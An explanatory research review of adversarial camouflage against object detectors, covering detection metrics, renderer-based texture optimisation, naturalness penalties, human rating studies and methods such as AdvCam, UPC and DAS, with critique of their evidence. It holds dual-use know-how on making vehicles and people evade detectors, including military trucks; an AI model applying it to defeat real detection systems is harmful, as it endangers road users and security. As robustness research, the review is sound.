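# Adversarial camouflage that people do not notice, and what a natural appearance costs in evading detectors

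## What it means for a detector-evading pattern to be inconspicuous

Adversarial camouflage is a pattern covering much or all of an object's surface that makes an object detector miss or misclassify the object. An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the things in an image and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score. An optimisation program generates the patterns. Most of the research concerns vehicles, because self-driving cars rely on detectors to find other traffic and armies have an interest in hiding trucks from the software on a drone.

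Researchers have published detector-evading vehicle patterns since at least 2019, and in simulation the strong ones make a detector fail almost completely. They also tend to look bizarre, so a person notices the vehicle at once, perhaps sooner than without the pattern. Can a pattern look ordinary to people and still defeat the detector, and how much less effective does it become? These questions are hard to answer partly because researchers use words like "natural", "plausible" and "imperceptible" for quite different properties.

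### What a detector outputs, and how AP@0.5 scores it

*A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) describes a detector's usual output as a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. To mark a box right or wrong, an evaluator divides the area it shares with the true box around the object by the area the two cover together. The standard threshold comes from the computer-vision competition described in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2015), which required this ratio to exceed 50%. A box of the right size can slide sideways by just under a third of its width and still pass. If the detector draws five boxes on one truck, one counts as correct and the other four as false detections. A truck with no matching box counts as a miss.

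The evaluator then sorts all the boxes by confidence and goes down the list. At each step, precision is the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall and ranges from 0 to 1. AP@0.5 is the AP at the 50% overlap threshold. Padilla and colleagues work through a small case with 24 boxes and 15 real objects, at a looser threshold of 30%. The top box is correct, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/15. The second is wrong, so precision falls to 1/2. By the bottom of the list, 7 of the 24 boxes are correct, for a precision of 0.29 and a recall of 0.47. AP is 24.56%, or 26.84% under an older rule that uses only eleven fixed points on the curve. Because the same detections can give different scores, small differences in AP between papers mean little, and only comparisons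 within a single test are worth trusting.

### Optimising a texture through a renderer

A vehicle in a simulator consists of a mesh, which gives its shape, and a texture, a flat image that wraps around the mesh like paint. A renderer draws the vehicle from some camera position and pastes it over a background. The detector scores the resulting picture, and a loss function turns that score into a single number, which is high when the detector's confidence that a vehicle is present is high. If the renderer is differentiable, the chain rule, applied back through the detector and the renderer, gives the direction in which to change each texture pixel to lower the loss. An optimizer changes the texture slightly in that direction, then repeats the process many thousands of times with different views, distances and lighting.

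Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, write the goal as an average. In slightly tidied notation:

minimise over T: mean over c of L( F( R(T, c) + B ), y )

Here T is the texture; c is the camera angle, distance and lighting; R is the renderer; B is the background; F is the detector; y is the true label; and L is the evasion loss. A texture can score well on average and still fail completely from a few viewpoints, so Lou and colleagues built their method around finding and suppressing those viewpoints.

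For a texture that its makers optimised mainly for evasion, an instructive case is the army truck of Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*. They put a model of an M923 truck at 25 positions in a scene built with the Unreal Engine 5 game engine, with the camera 5 to 35 metres away, and set aside eight of the positions for testing. Only the body and the tarpaulin carried the pattern, because nobody paints wheels and exhaust pipes. The loss penalised the detector's confidence in any class at all for boxes lying mostly on the truck, with a small extra penalty for overlap with the true box and another for roughness in the texture. They optimised against one detector, YOLOv8, and then tried the result on five others. The AP@0.5 values were:

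| Texture | YOLOv8 (attacked) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | 0.7295 | 0.7216 | 0.6132 | 0.8377 | 0.6361 | 0.6441 |
| Ordinary military camouflage | 0.8057 | 0.7305 | 0.6518 | 0.7770 | 0.6317 | 0.6619 |
| Random noise | 0.6705 | 0.7214 | 0.5537 | 0.8202 | 0.5948 | 0.6470 |
| Optimised texture | 0.0099 | 0.0491 | 0.1381 | 0.3157 | 0.2410 | 0.2600 |

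Whatever its effect on people, ordinary military camouflage made the truck easier to detect for four of the six models, including YOLOv8.

Optimised textures look garish because nothing in the evasion loss measures how they look to people. The optimiser changes each pixel in whatever way lowers the detector's score, and the loss penalises clashing colours no more than olive green. Ordinary paint schemes barely change the score, probably because detectors are trained on photographs of trucks in ordinary paint, so the search ends up with patterns not found on real trucks. Dimitriu and colleagues used 2,000 images of random noise to stand in for adversarial patterns when training their renderer. They call their texture "visually plausible" because of the roughness penalty, but that penalty only measures differences between neighbouring pixels, so it allows a large patch of pure magenta. Raising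 the penalty to a thousand times its normal weight produced an almost plain black truck, which the detector found again. Dimitriu and colleagues report no human ratings and no printed pattern.

The headline figure of 0.0099 also needs some care. Dimitriu and colleagues assign 17,000 images to training and 8,000 to testing, but report that they optimised the texture on "the 8000 unseen samples". If this is literally true, they tested on their training images. A detector can also have a low AP and still find the truck. FCOS scored an AP of 0.24 on the optimised texture but found the truck in 55% of the images, because AP also falls when correct boxes have low confidence and rank below false ones.

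Later textures evade detectors better. The texture in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lowered YOLOv3's AP from 90.17% on a normal car to 2.16%, compared with 13.19% for the best earlier pattern they tested. Lou and colleagues report a further average reduction of about 6% against their best competitors, in simulation and in physical tests.

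### White-box, black-box and transfer

In a white-box test, the attacker uses the internals of the detector under attack, as Dimitriu and colleagues did with YOLOv8. In a black-box test, as *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) defines it, the attacker makes the pattern on a surrogate model and tries it on a victim model with different parameters. Transfer is how well the pattern still works on the victim model. In the table above, the optimised texture leaves an AP of 0.01 on the attacked model and between 0.05 and 0.32 on the rest, which is fairly good transfer. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) warns against assuming that patches tuned to one network and one dataset will transfer, and reports that patches made on larger models transfer better.

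Transfer also includes the step from simulation to the physical world. Liang and colleagues printed their textures for 1:24 scale models of an Audi and found the physical tests harder than the simulated ones. A real attacker would face an unknown detector and have to use real paint, so black-box and printed results deserve more weight than white-box figures.

### Not seen, or seen and not suspected

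Biologists have studied camouflage for longer than machine learning researchers have. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* (Galloway, Green and colleagues, 2020), a review of how predators defeat camouflage, distinguishes several strategies that the adversarial literature tends to treat as one.

Background matching means that a surface resembles its surroundings in colour, lightness, contrast and pattern. An animal loses the benefit when it leaves the patch it matches, and so does a truck, which spends most of its working life on the move. In a complex habitat, a good match for one patch may make an animal more visible in the next (Price, Green and colleagues, 2019, *Background matching and disruptive coloration as habitat-specific strategies for camouflage*).

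A disruptive pattern uses contrasting markings to create false edges and break up the true outline. Because it hides shape, it doesn't have to match any one background as closely. Shore crabs use both disruption and background matching. Galloway and colleagues describe crabs in cluttered rock pools as having more disruptive markings, and crabs on uniform mudflats as relying on a match with the mud. *Efficiency Analysis of Disruptive Color in Military Camouflage Patterns* makes the same distinction, contrasting disruptive colour with the traditional view that the spots on a vehicle should match those in the background. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* classifies both strategies as ways of avoiding detection.

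A detector-evading pattern can be inconspicuous because it looks like plausible decoration, such as graffiti on a delivery van. People see the van but don't wonder about the paint. Liveries, stickers and rust can work the same way. The closest parallel in biology is masquerade, in which a predator sees a caterpillar but takes it for a twig. The parallel is inexact because people still recognize the van as a van and miss only the pattern's purpose.

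Matched or disruptive surfaces have a different goal from decoration, so they need different tests. For a matched or disruptive surface, researchers should measure how often people miss the vehicle or how long they take to find it. For decoration, they should instead ask people whether the vehicle looks normal or whether anything about it seems suspicious. A pattern can pass one test and fail the other. Woodland camouflage stands out in a supermarket car park, and a mural that would go unnoticed in a city would be conspicuous in a forest. A high naturalness score therefore doesn't show that a vehicle is hidden.

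### The objective, and what a constraint can cost

Most attempts at an inconspicuous pattern keep the optimisation loop and add a term:

total loss = evasion loss + weight × naturalness loss

The naturalness loss is a number that grows as the texture departs from a chosen standard of natural appearance, so its effect depends on that standard. The roughness penalty on the army truck is one such loss. *VFACamou* (2026), a method for hiding people from drones, uses one term that penalises colours far from a military palette and another that keeps local contrast within a set range. Another approach drops the penalty and limits the search, for instance to pictures that a pretrained image generator can produce.

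Neither kind of restriction can improve the best attainable evasion loss on the detector and scenes used for training. Every natural-looking texture was already available to the free search, so the minimum over the natural ones cannot lie below the minimum over all of them. For the weighted version a little algebra shows more, namely that a heavier weight never helps evasion. Write E for the evasion loss and N for the naturalness loss, and let A and B be the textures that minimise the total loss at a small weight w and a larger weight v. Then

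E(A) + wN(A) ≤ E(B) + wN(B)

E(B) + vN(B) ≤ E(A) + vN(A)

Adding the two lines gives (v − w)(N(B) − N(A)) ≤ 0, so N(B) ≤ N(A), which means B looks at least as natural as A. The first line then gives E(A) ≤ E(B).

Authors do sometimes report that a constrained pattern beat a free one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns true minima on the training detector and scenes, because experiments usually measure something else. One explanation is overfitting. A free texture can exploit quirks of one detector, or of a simulator whose lighting and materials differ from the real world's, and those gains disappear when the detector changes or the pattern is printed. A constraint that rules out such quirks makes the pattern slightly less effective in training, but may make up for it under these new conditions. Smooth patterns also lose less in print, where ink and camera blur destroy fine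 detail.

There is decent evidence for the other explanation, that the free search never reached its minimum. Dimitriu and colleagues found that the attack's strength depended on the texture's starting colour. Black worked best on most detectors, while random noise and the truck's own paint gave weaker attacks. That should not happen if the search reliably finds the best texture. Their roughness penalty also helped or hurt the attack depending on the other terms in the loss. It raised YOLOv8's AP from 0.0283 to 0.0373 when added to the confidence term alone, but lowered it from 0.0189 to 0.0099 when added to the confidence and overlap terms together. In the second case, it also lowered the AP on all five unseen detectors. I would not rely heavily on that second comparison, because the row without the penalty is identical in the AP and detection-rate tables, which looks like a copying error.

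Liang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. When a simulated car is far away, the renderer samples only some points of its texture, and the plain method updates those points and leaves the others unchanged. Liang and colleagues copied each update to nearby unsampled points on the surface. AP fell from 11.75% to 3.45% on the attacked YOLOv3, and from 40.95% to 18.33% on the unseen Faster R-CNN. The plain method could have produced this better texture too, but did not find it. These are test scores, not training losses, so some of the gain may come from better generalisation to new views. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the optimisation takes a shortcut by concentrating the attack on a vehicle's front and rear, leaving the sides with little effect.

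### The share of the attack kept

To compare costs across studies one can ask what fraction of the drop in AP survives the demand for a natural look:

share kept = (clean AP − natural AP) / (clean AP − less constrained AP)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector scores 0.70 on the clean vehicle, 0.30 on the unconstrained pattern and 0.40 on the natural-looking one. The unconstrained pattern lowers the score by 0.40 and the natural-looking one lowers it by 0.30, so the natural-looking pattern achieves 75% of the unconstrained pattern's reduction.

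The army truck tests provide measured values of this share, but for smoothness rather than naturalness. With the confidence term alone, the attack kept 99% of its effect on YOLOv8 when the roughness penalty was added, but only 75% on FCOS. With the overlap term included, the share on YOLOv8 was 101%, which is possible for the reasons above. Each share therefore applies only to the detector and test used to measure it.

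The share of attack strength that a natural-looking pattern retains also depends heavily on which pattern it is compared with. Liang and colleagues tested Dual Attention Suppression, a 2021 method that aimed at a natural look and covered only part of the car. It lowered YOLOv3's AP from 90.17% to 86.81%. That reduction was 9% as large as the one from a full-coverage 2022 pattern, which lowered AP to 52.56%, and 4% as large as the one from Liang and colleagues' own texture. Neither percentage isolates the effect of looking natural, because the methods also differ in coverage and in the quality of the optimisation. To isolate it, both patterns should come from the same procedure, with only the naturalness requirement changed.

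Even a fair comparison of this kind needs a control, because unusual paint alone may confuse a detector. The control should be a harmless pattern about as unusual as the adversarial one, with similar colours and coverage, but not optimised against a detector. On the army truck, random noise alone lowered YOLOv8's score from 0.73 to 0.67, and scores for the three unoptimised textures spanned a range of 0.14. In the toy example, if an equally loud but harmless mural scored 0.45, then 0.25 of the natural pattern's 0.30 drop would come from the unusual paint and only 0.05 from the optimisation. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* included such controls for its patches, including a plain grey patch, a random one and a Seurat painting that looked much like the learned pattern. Studies with human raters need the same kind of control, because people may mark down an adversarial car only because it looks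 unusual.

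## How people rate and look at adversarially painted cars

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people computer-rendered cars in seven finishes: five published adversarial patterns, normal paintwork, and a harmless but unusual decorative painting as a control. Their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset contains naturalness ratings and a record of eye movements for every image. Compared with normal paintwork, the harmless painting lowered naturalness ratings by most of the amount that the adversarial patterns did.

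### What earlier papers had tested

Li and colleagues first surveyed 48 papers on physical-world attacks, which alter an object rather than an image file. Twenty of the papers called their attack natural or stealthy, and by Li and colleagues' count, 11 of those 20 ran no experiment to support the claim. The true number may be higher, because the table in their supplement names no test for 14 of the 20. Of the other six, one used computed measures of colour difference and image similarity, and five used human participants. One of those five asked people only to say what the object was. The remaining four asked about naturalness, but they used a yes-or-no question, a score out of ten, a ranking, and a choice of the most natural patch, so their results cannot be compared.

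Eleven of the 20 papers (the groups overlap) assumed that a pattern looks natural if it closely imitates a natural image. Nobody had established that an arbitrary natural image looks natural on a car.

### The images and the raters

Li and colleagues rendered the cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They showed each finish at a crossroads and in a car park, by day and by night, at 5, 8 and 10 metres, and from 32 combinations of camera angles, giving 384 images per finish and 2,688 in all. Two of the attacks, CAMOU and MeshAdv, do not imitate a picture. The other three, UPC, AdvCam and DAS, keep their pattern close to a chosen picture, such as a cat or a smiling face. The harmless painting used similar pictures that were not optimised against any model.

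The participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then typed a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) in front of a dark screen. Each person rated 320 different images, and each image received 15 ratings, of which at least 10 remained after quality control. According to the instructions in Li and colleagues' supplement, participants judged whether the picture was "natural and beautiful" in a real-world setting. This combines two questions, since a rusty van can look natural even though few people would call it beautiful.

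Raters agreed only loosely. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the images rather than the raters, was 0.22 at first. Li and colleagues raised it to 0.34 by discarding the ratings that fitted worst with the rest, which would raise agreement in almost any data. But averages are more reliable than single ratings. If 0.34 describes single ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of ten ratings a reliability of 10 × 0.34 / (1 + 9 × 0.34), or about 0.84.

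### How much of the gap comes from decoration

The table shows the mean ratings and the accuracy of an image classifier, a model that names the object in a picture without drawing a box around it. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Finish | Imitates a picture | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean car | no | 3.93 | 77.33% |
| Harmless painting | yes | 2.85 | 66.75% |
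| MeshAdv | no | 2.77 | 38.27% |
| UPC | yes | 2.48 | 41.73% |
| AdvCam | yes | 2.44 | 40.80% |
| DAS | yes | 2.30 | 35.87% |
| CAMOU | no | 2.13 | 41.73% |

Even the clean car scored a point below "excellent", perhaps because it was visibly a simulation. MeshAdv, the best-rated attack, scored 1.16 points less than the clean car, but harmless painting alone lowered the score by 1.08 points. So about 93% of MeshAdv's drop would have occurred without an attack, compared with 60% for CAMOU, the worst-rated attack.

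UPC is the closest match to the harmless painting, because Li and colleagues made it with the same ten pictures. It scored 0.37 points lower than the harmless painting. If the two covered similar parts of the car, this difference is a fair estimate of how much the optimisation itself affected a picture's look.

Decoration might lower the score less on a real decorated vehicle. The pictures included cats, birds, flowers, Pikachu and Hello Kitty, and participants remarked that the Pikachu sat oddly on the car. A courier company's livery could have scored higher, so 2.85 is not necessarily the score for plausible decoration in general.

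The best-rated attack, MeshAdv, imitates no picture, which also weakens the case for the methods that do. AdvCam and DAS were both presented as more natural-looking than their rivals, but both scored below MeshAdv. These ratings call for some caution because Li and colleagues rebuilt all five attacks themselves and had to find substitutes on the internet for the pictures that UPC and AdvCam used.

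Without any optimisation, the painting also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, or 26% to 30% of the reduction each attack achieved.

Li and colleagues also plotted ratings against attack strength on ResNet152, a classifier not used to make the patterns. They report that higher naturalness generally went with weaker attacks, though some viewing conditions favoured both naturalness and attack strength. The five attacks in the table show little sign of a trade-off. MeshAdv had the highest rating and the second-strongest effect, while CAMOU had the lowest rating and tied for the weakest effect. The general relationship may be largely due to the clean and painted cars, which are bound to be both natural-looking and weak. The five methods also differ in much besides naturalness, so the table can't be used to measure how much a natural appearance weakens an attack.

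### Distance, light and the choice of picture

Viewing conditions changed the ratings more than the choice of picture did. Li and colleagues found that cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and that changing the conditions raised naturalness by up to 34.73%. Camera angle also mattered, but it's unclear which angles were best because the paper and its supplement disagree. The paper gives a pitch (the camera's angle above the car) of 0° and a yaw (its direction around the car) of 90°. The supplement lists no pitch below 22.5°, and its counts of pitch and yaw settings are the reverse of the paper's.

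Background made no detectable difference, but both backgrounds were places where people expect to see cars.

The picture itself had a smaller effect, with a cat rated best. Replacing the bird with the cat raised UPC's rating by 8.09%, AdvCam's by 6.01% and DAS's by 5.04%. On a score near 2.5, an 8% gain is 0.2 points, which would still leave UPC below the harmless painting.

Li and colleagues suspected that people's ratings depended on how well a picture suited a car, and tested this in a second study with 28 people. Half of them compared pairs of pictures by which would look more natural on a car, and preferred the cat, the dog and Pikachu. The other half judged the same pictures without considering a car, and preferred the flower, the bird and the cat. The difference was statistically significant. This undercuts the assumption behind the 11 papers that equated naturalness with imitating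 a natural image, because a picture that looks natural by itself may look wrong on a car.

The conditions also affected some attacks more than others, enough to change their ranking. UPC was rated 0.04 points more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam was rated more natural from 10 metres, or at yaw angles of 135° and 180°. A researcher who photographed both cars from a single position could therefore find either one more natural, depending on the position.

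To prevent this, Li and colleagues propose a standard set of ten images per pattern, covering five yaw and two pitch angles. They fix the distance at 5 metres, arguing that any distance gives the same result. This seems inconsistent with their own finding that the order of UPC and AdvCam reverses at 10 metres. Testing at several distances seems safer.

### Where people looked

Li and colleagues combined the gaze records for each image into a map of where people had looked, then measured how concentrated the gaze was and how much of it fell on the car. People rated a car as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated and when more of it fell on the car. The relationship with the amount of gaze on the car was statistically stronger.

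Li and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit this by making patterns that draw the eye elsewhere, but the evidence for that is weak. A paint job's strangeness may both attract the eye and lower the rating, in which case the paint would look just as strange if people's gaze were drawn elsewhere. The participants also knew they were about to rate the image, so they had a reason to inspect whatever looked odd.

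DAS was designed to escape human attention, but neither people's gaze nor their ratings give any sign that the design worked. Li and colleagues found no distinctive gaze behaviour for DAS compared with the other attacks (an average p-value of 0.967), though this doesn't prove that there is no difference. DAS also had the second-lowest rating of the seven finishes.

The gaze maps add up where people looked over the full 2.5 seconds, so they don't show how soon anyone noticed the car. *Simultaneously Localize, Segment and Rank the Camouflaged Objects* (2021) uses eye tracking to measure this for camouflaged objects. It ranks them by the median time that several observers took to notice them, calculated from the observers' fixations.

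### An automatic rater trained on the human scores

Collecting ratings is slow, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), to predict them. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, or feature vector, and also learns one reference vector for each of the five rating levels. It compares the image with each reference by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and converts the five cosines into probabilities:

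p(level k) = exp(cos(image, reference k)) / sum over all five levels of exp(cos(image, reference j))

The predicted score is the average of the levels from 1 to 5, weighted by these probabilities. Because a cosine is always between −1 and 1, the formula as printed can only give scores between about 1.9 and 4.1. The output is therefore better suited to ranking images than to replacing a human score.

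Training jointly reduces three errors. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and human mean ratings. The second is the mismatch between the predicted probabilities and the spread of human ratings, which preserves information about disagreement between people. The third is the mismatch between the human gaze map and a map of the image regions that drove the network's prediction. Li and colleagues added the third because other networks were basing their scores on irrelevant parts of the background.

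They measured agreement with people by rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A rough conversion that assumes normally distributed scores gives the share of image pairs the rater would order as people do. Guessing would get half the pairs right.

| Test images | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cars, attacks seen in training | 0.75 | 78% |
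| Simulated cars, attacks left out of training | 0.55 | 69% |
| Photographs of a toy car | 0.43 | 65% |

The lower two rows are most relevant to anyone with a new pattern or a real vehicle. Li and colleagues took the 504 photographs in three places in their laboratory, using a toy car with printed patterns stuck on it.

Most of DPA's performance comes from training on the human ratings. Li and colleagues trained a standard network on the same ratings without the two extra terms, and it scored 0.69 on the simulated cars. Measures not trained on the ratings scored far lower. SSIM, a common formula for structural similarity between two images, scored 0.46. LPIPS, which compares images through a network's internal features, scored 0.11, and its score was negative on the toy-car photographs. A low LPIPS distance is therefore poor evidence that a painted car looks normal.

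Li and colleagues then used DPA in an attack. They subtracted its predicted rating, multiplied by a weight, from the loss that DAS minimises, so that minimising the loss would raise the rating as well as weaken the classifier. Because only the naturalness term changes, this comes close to isolating the effect of naturalness on attack strength. Eleven new participants rated the results. Nothing changed noticeably at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 2 the rating rose by 18.93%, and Li and colleagues report that attack strength also rose by 2.70%.

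Here, a more natural look did not make the attack less effective, which could be because the original search was imperfect or because of better transfer. But the experiment was small, tested only one attack, and used a classifier rather than a detector to score it. Li and colleagues also make small mistakes in reporting the results. They give the same 18.93% gain for a weight of 3, and they call that result significant although its test statistic of 3.82 is just below the usual threshold of about 3.93.

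### Rating a car and searching for one

The PAN participants were students who viewed simulated cars on a screen, and six of the seven finishes they saw were unusual. In traffic, an adversarial car would be surrounded by plain ones and might stand out more, or people on their way somewhere might not think about it at all. The study doesn't show which would happen, because nobody asked the participants whether they suspected a trick.

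No one asked the participants to find a vehicle, either. In a search task, an experimenter shows people a scene, tells them to locate the target as fast as they can, and records how long they take or what share succeed within a time limit. Naturalness ratings can even fall when a car is better concealed. Darkness lowered the ratings in PAN, but it usually makes a car harder to see.

Search times are noisy because each one depends heavily on where a person happens to look first, so researchers need to collect many of them. In *Mapping Parameter Space Using Human Detection Metrics*, Duijnhouwer (2026) generated 18,000 synthetic images of camouflaged targets in grassland and fitted a statistical model to people's responses. Duijnhouwer also describes a less noisy method from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The observer looks straight at the target, moves their gaze away until the target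 disappears from peripheral vision, and then moves back until it reappears. The angle at which it reappears correlates strongly with average search time (0.84 to 0.89), but each image takes three measurements and the observers need training. The patterns in Duijnhouwer's study were ordinary camouflage with no adversarial component.

*GANmouflage* (2022), which textures an object to blend into a particular scene, used a simpler search test. Participants had up to 60 seconds to click on the hidden object, and the experimenters recorded whether they hit it and how long they took. Each person saw each image only once, because someone who had already found the object would know where to look. These objects weren't adversarial either, and no timed search test with adversarially painted cars has turned up.

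Later studies of adversarial patterns have mostly relied on ratings. *CNCA* (2024), a method for generating customised vehicle camouflage, used a five-point naturalness scale with a normal car as the control, and compared the scores with a detector's AP instead of a classifier's accuracy. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) had 32 people rate the naturalness of artificially damaged traffic signs. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used edited photographs instead of simulated cars, and asked people which vehicle looked most natural and which best matched a reference area of the scene. The matching question comes closer to testing concealment, but viewers still know where the vehicle is.

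*IAP* (2025), a method for making adversarial patches that are hard to see, directly tested whether people suspect an image has been altered. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, saw 20 pairs of images, one clean and one altered in each. For each pair, they said which image was adversarial, or answered "both" or "neither". They correctly picked out the IAP image 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for a comparison method. The patches were faint changes to digital images, so the result doesn't carry over to a patterned car, but researchers could ask people the same question about one.

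## Patterns that imitate rust, stains and stickers

People who rated cars in the PAN study gave lower scores to those with cats, birds or cartoon characters on them, but they saw no rusty cars. Old vehicles and street signs often have rust, stains or stickers, which passers-by rarely question. Between 2019 and 2024, several research groups tried to disguise attacks as such markings. They had to express "looks like rust" or "looks like a sticker" as a number that an optimiser could lower. Some compared the pattern's texture with a photograph of the material, while others kept the pattern close to a particular picture, pixel by pixel.

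### Measuring style with Gram matrices

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, compared textures, in a method they call AdvCam. They borrowed the comparison from neural style transfer, a technique for redrawing a photograph in the manner of a chosen painting. An image-recognition network processes a picture in layers, and each layer has many channels that respond to features such as a colour, an edge or a kind of grain. Write F_i(p) for the response of channel i at position p. The Gram matrix of the layer has one entry for each pair of channels:

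G_ij = sum over all positions p of F_i(p) × F_j(p)

The style loss is the squared difference between the pattern's Gram matrix and that of a reference photograph, summed over all entries and layers. A large entry in a Gram matrix means two features tend to occur in the same places.

Here is an invented example with two channels, one for brownness and one for roughness, and four positions on a surface.

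| Surface | Brown | Rough | Brown–brown, brown–rough, rough–rough | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference photograph of rust | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | n/a |
| Same rust, moved | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Smooth brown next to rough grey | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | 8 |

Moving the rust does not change the style loss, because summing over positions discards location. The optimiser can therefore put rust wherever it most disrupts the network. Separating the brown from the roughness adds 8 to the style loss, because the brown–rough entry appears twice in the matrix and each copy is off by 2 (2² + 2² = 8). This penalty applies even if smooth brown would have fooled the network better.

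AdvCam's full loss is

total loss = style + content + smoothness + λ × adversarial loss

The content loss compares the altered image with the original in the network's deeper layers, so that a stained stop sign still looks like a stop sign. Duan and colleagues treat it as optional when the altered area has no particular content. The smoothness loss is a roughness penalty like the one used for the army truck. The adversarial loss is the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the true class. If the attacker wants a specific wrong class, the loss also subtracts the logarithm of that class's probability. A mask confines all changes to a region the attacker picks by hand.

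The weight λ multiplies the adversarial loss here, so raising it favours evasion over appearance. Suppose that separating brown from roughness in the example would lower the adversarial loss by 0.004. At λ = 1,000, the weighted loss falls by 4, which is less than the style penalty of 8, so the optimiser keeps the rust. At λ = 4,000, it falls by 16, which is more than the penalty, so the optimiser removes the rust.

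### Stained signs and printed logos

Duan and colleagues used AdvCam to attack image classifiers and left detectors to future work. An attack on a classifier only has to make it mislabel one picture, whereas a detector has many overlapping chances to find the object. They used one copy of VGG-19, a standard classifier from 2014, to make their images and tested them on a second copy that they had trained separately, which is an easier test than attacking an unfamiliar design.

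Duan and colleagues tested the effects of λ and region size by altering 2,000 photographs from 50 categories, with λ between 1,000 and 10,000 and a square region between 40 and 120 pixels wide. Raising λ increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the region increased it by up to 40%. An attacker may therefore gain more by enlarging the stain than by raising λ. They did not have people judge the pictures at each setting, so the experiment does not show how much worse a higher λ makes the result look.

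Their human study used different images. They took 150 photographs of objects such as bins, backpacks and mailboxes, and raised λ for each until the attack worked, which it did for 122 of them. They then showed the successful images, one at a time, to 130 people online and asked whether each looked "natural and realistic". People said yes for 80.7% of AdvCam images, 77.3% of images from PGD, a method that changes each pixel by a small bounded amount, and 19.0% of images with a conventional adversarial patch. The gap between AdvCam and PGD is only about one and a half standard errors, so the two were roughly level, and Duan and colleagues claim no more than that.

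The 80.7% figure has two weaknesses as evidence for disguise. The participants saw no unaltered photographs, so there is no baseline score to compare it with. The style also came from a second photograph of the same kind of object, so a bin, for example, was given the texture of another bin. The study included no rust or stains.

Duan and colleagues printed their patterns, including stains, on A3 or A4 paper, put them on or in place of the real object, and took 20 photographs with a phone from various angles and distances. During optimisation they had randomly rotated, resized and recoloured the patterns to prepare them for these varied conditions. The classifier labelled a street sign with stains in any of three styles a "barbershop", and a jersey with a Pikachu logo an "Irish terrier". PGD failed on the jersey even at its largest setting. These examples show that the printed attack can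 work, but Duan and colleagues give no success rates.

Another example, this one digital, altered posters on a wall behind a parked minivan without changing the vehicle itself. The classifier then labelled the minivan a traffic light. Few people would suspect the posters of causing the error, but the van loses this camouflage when it drives away.

### Staying close to one picture

A sticker or a mural has a shape that people recognise, which a Gram matrix can't preserve, since a face with its eyes and mouth shuffled keeps much the same texture. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the picture recognisable by setting a hard limit on how far each pixel can change. Its method, UPC, starts each step with an ordinary attack update, then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from a chosen natural image. If the limit were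 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.5 in the original could end up anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

UPC targets Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes boxes likely to contain an object and then labels the contents of the best ones. Attacking only the labeling stage worked less well, because new boxes could replace the ones that the pattern had spoiled. UPC therefore first reduces the number of good proposals, then also attacks the labels and box positions.

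Most of the tests involved people in patterned clothing, and they included unaltered natural images as a control, which many later vehicle studies lack. In simulated scenes, the detector found 98% of standing figures in plain clothes, 96% of those whose clothes carried the unaltered images, and 7% of those whose clothes carried eight optimised patterns. Optimisation therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop in detection, but it was far less effective against networks other than the one attacked. The attacked network detected 4% of walking figures in optimised patterns, while a version of Faster R-CNN with a different backbone detected 78% and YOLOv3 detected 69%.

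Huang and colleagues also covered two real cars, a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan, leaving the windows, lights and tyres clear. Without the patterns, the detector recognised the cars every time. With them, it recognised a car in 29 of 120 photographs (24%) and in 26% of video frames, and often reported a bird. The tests used full-size vehicles in five outdoor settings, which is rare in this literature, but the camera stayed 8 to 12 metres away and within 45 degrees of straight on. If the car patterns transfer as poorly as the clothing ones, a detector they were not designed to fool would find many more of the cars. Huang and colleagues did not test how people reacted to the patterns. They show what the patterns look like without the pixel limit but give no detection rates for that version, so the limit's effect on detection is unknown.

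Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, objected that UPC's car paint visibly contained parts of birds, including a head, and so attracted the attention it was supposed to avoid. Their own method, DAS, paints part of the car with a "seed" picture, such as a smiling-face sticker, and tries to keep its outlines intact. An edge detector marks the outlines, and the naturalness loss is

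sum over pixels of ((1 + 8 × edge) × change)²

where "edge" is 1 on an outline and 0 elsewhere. A change on an outline therefore costs 81 times as much as the same change in a flat area. The optimiser leaves the smile where it was and disturbs the colour around it.

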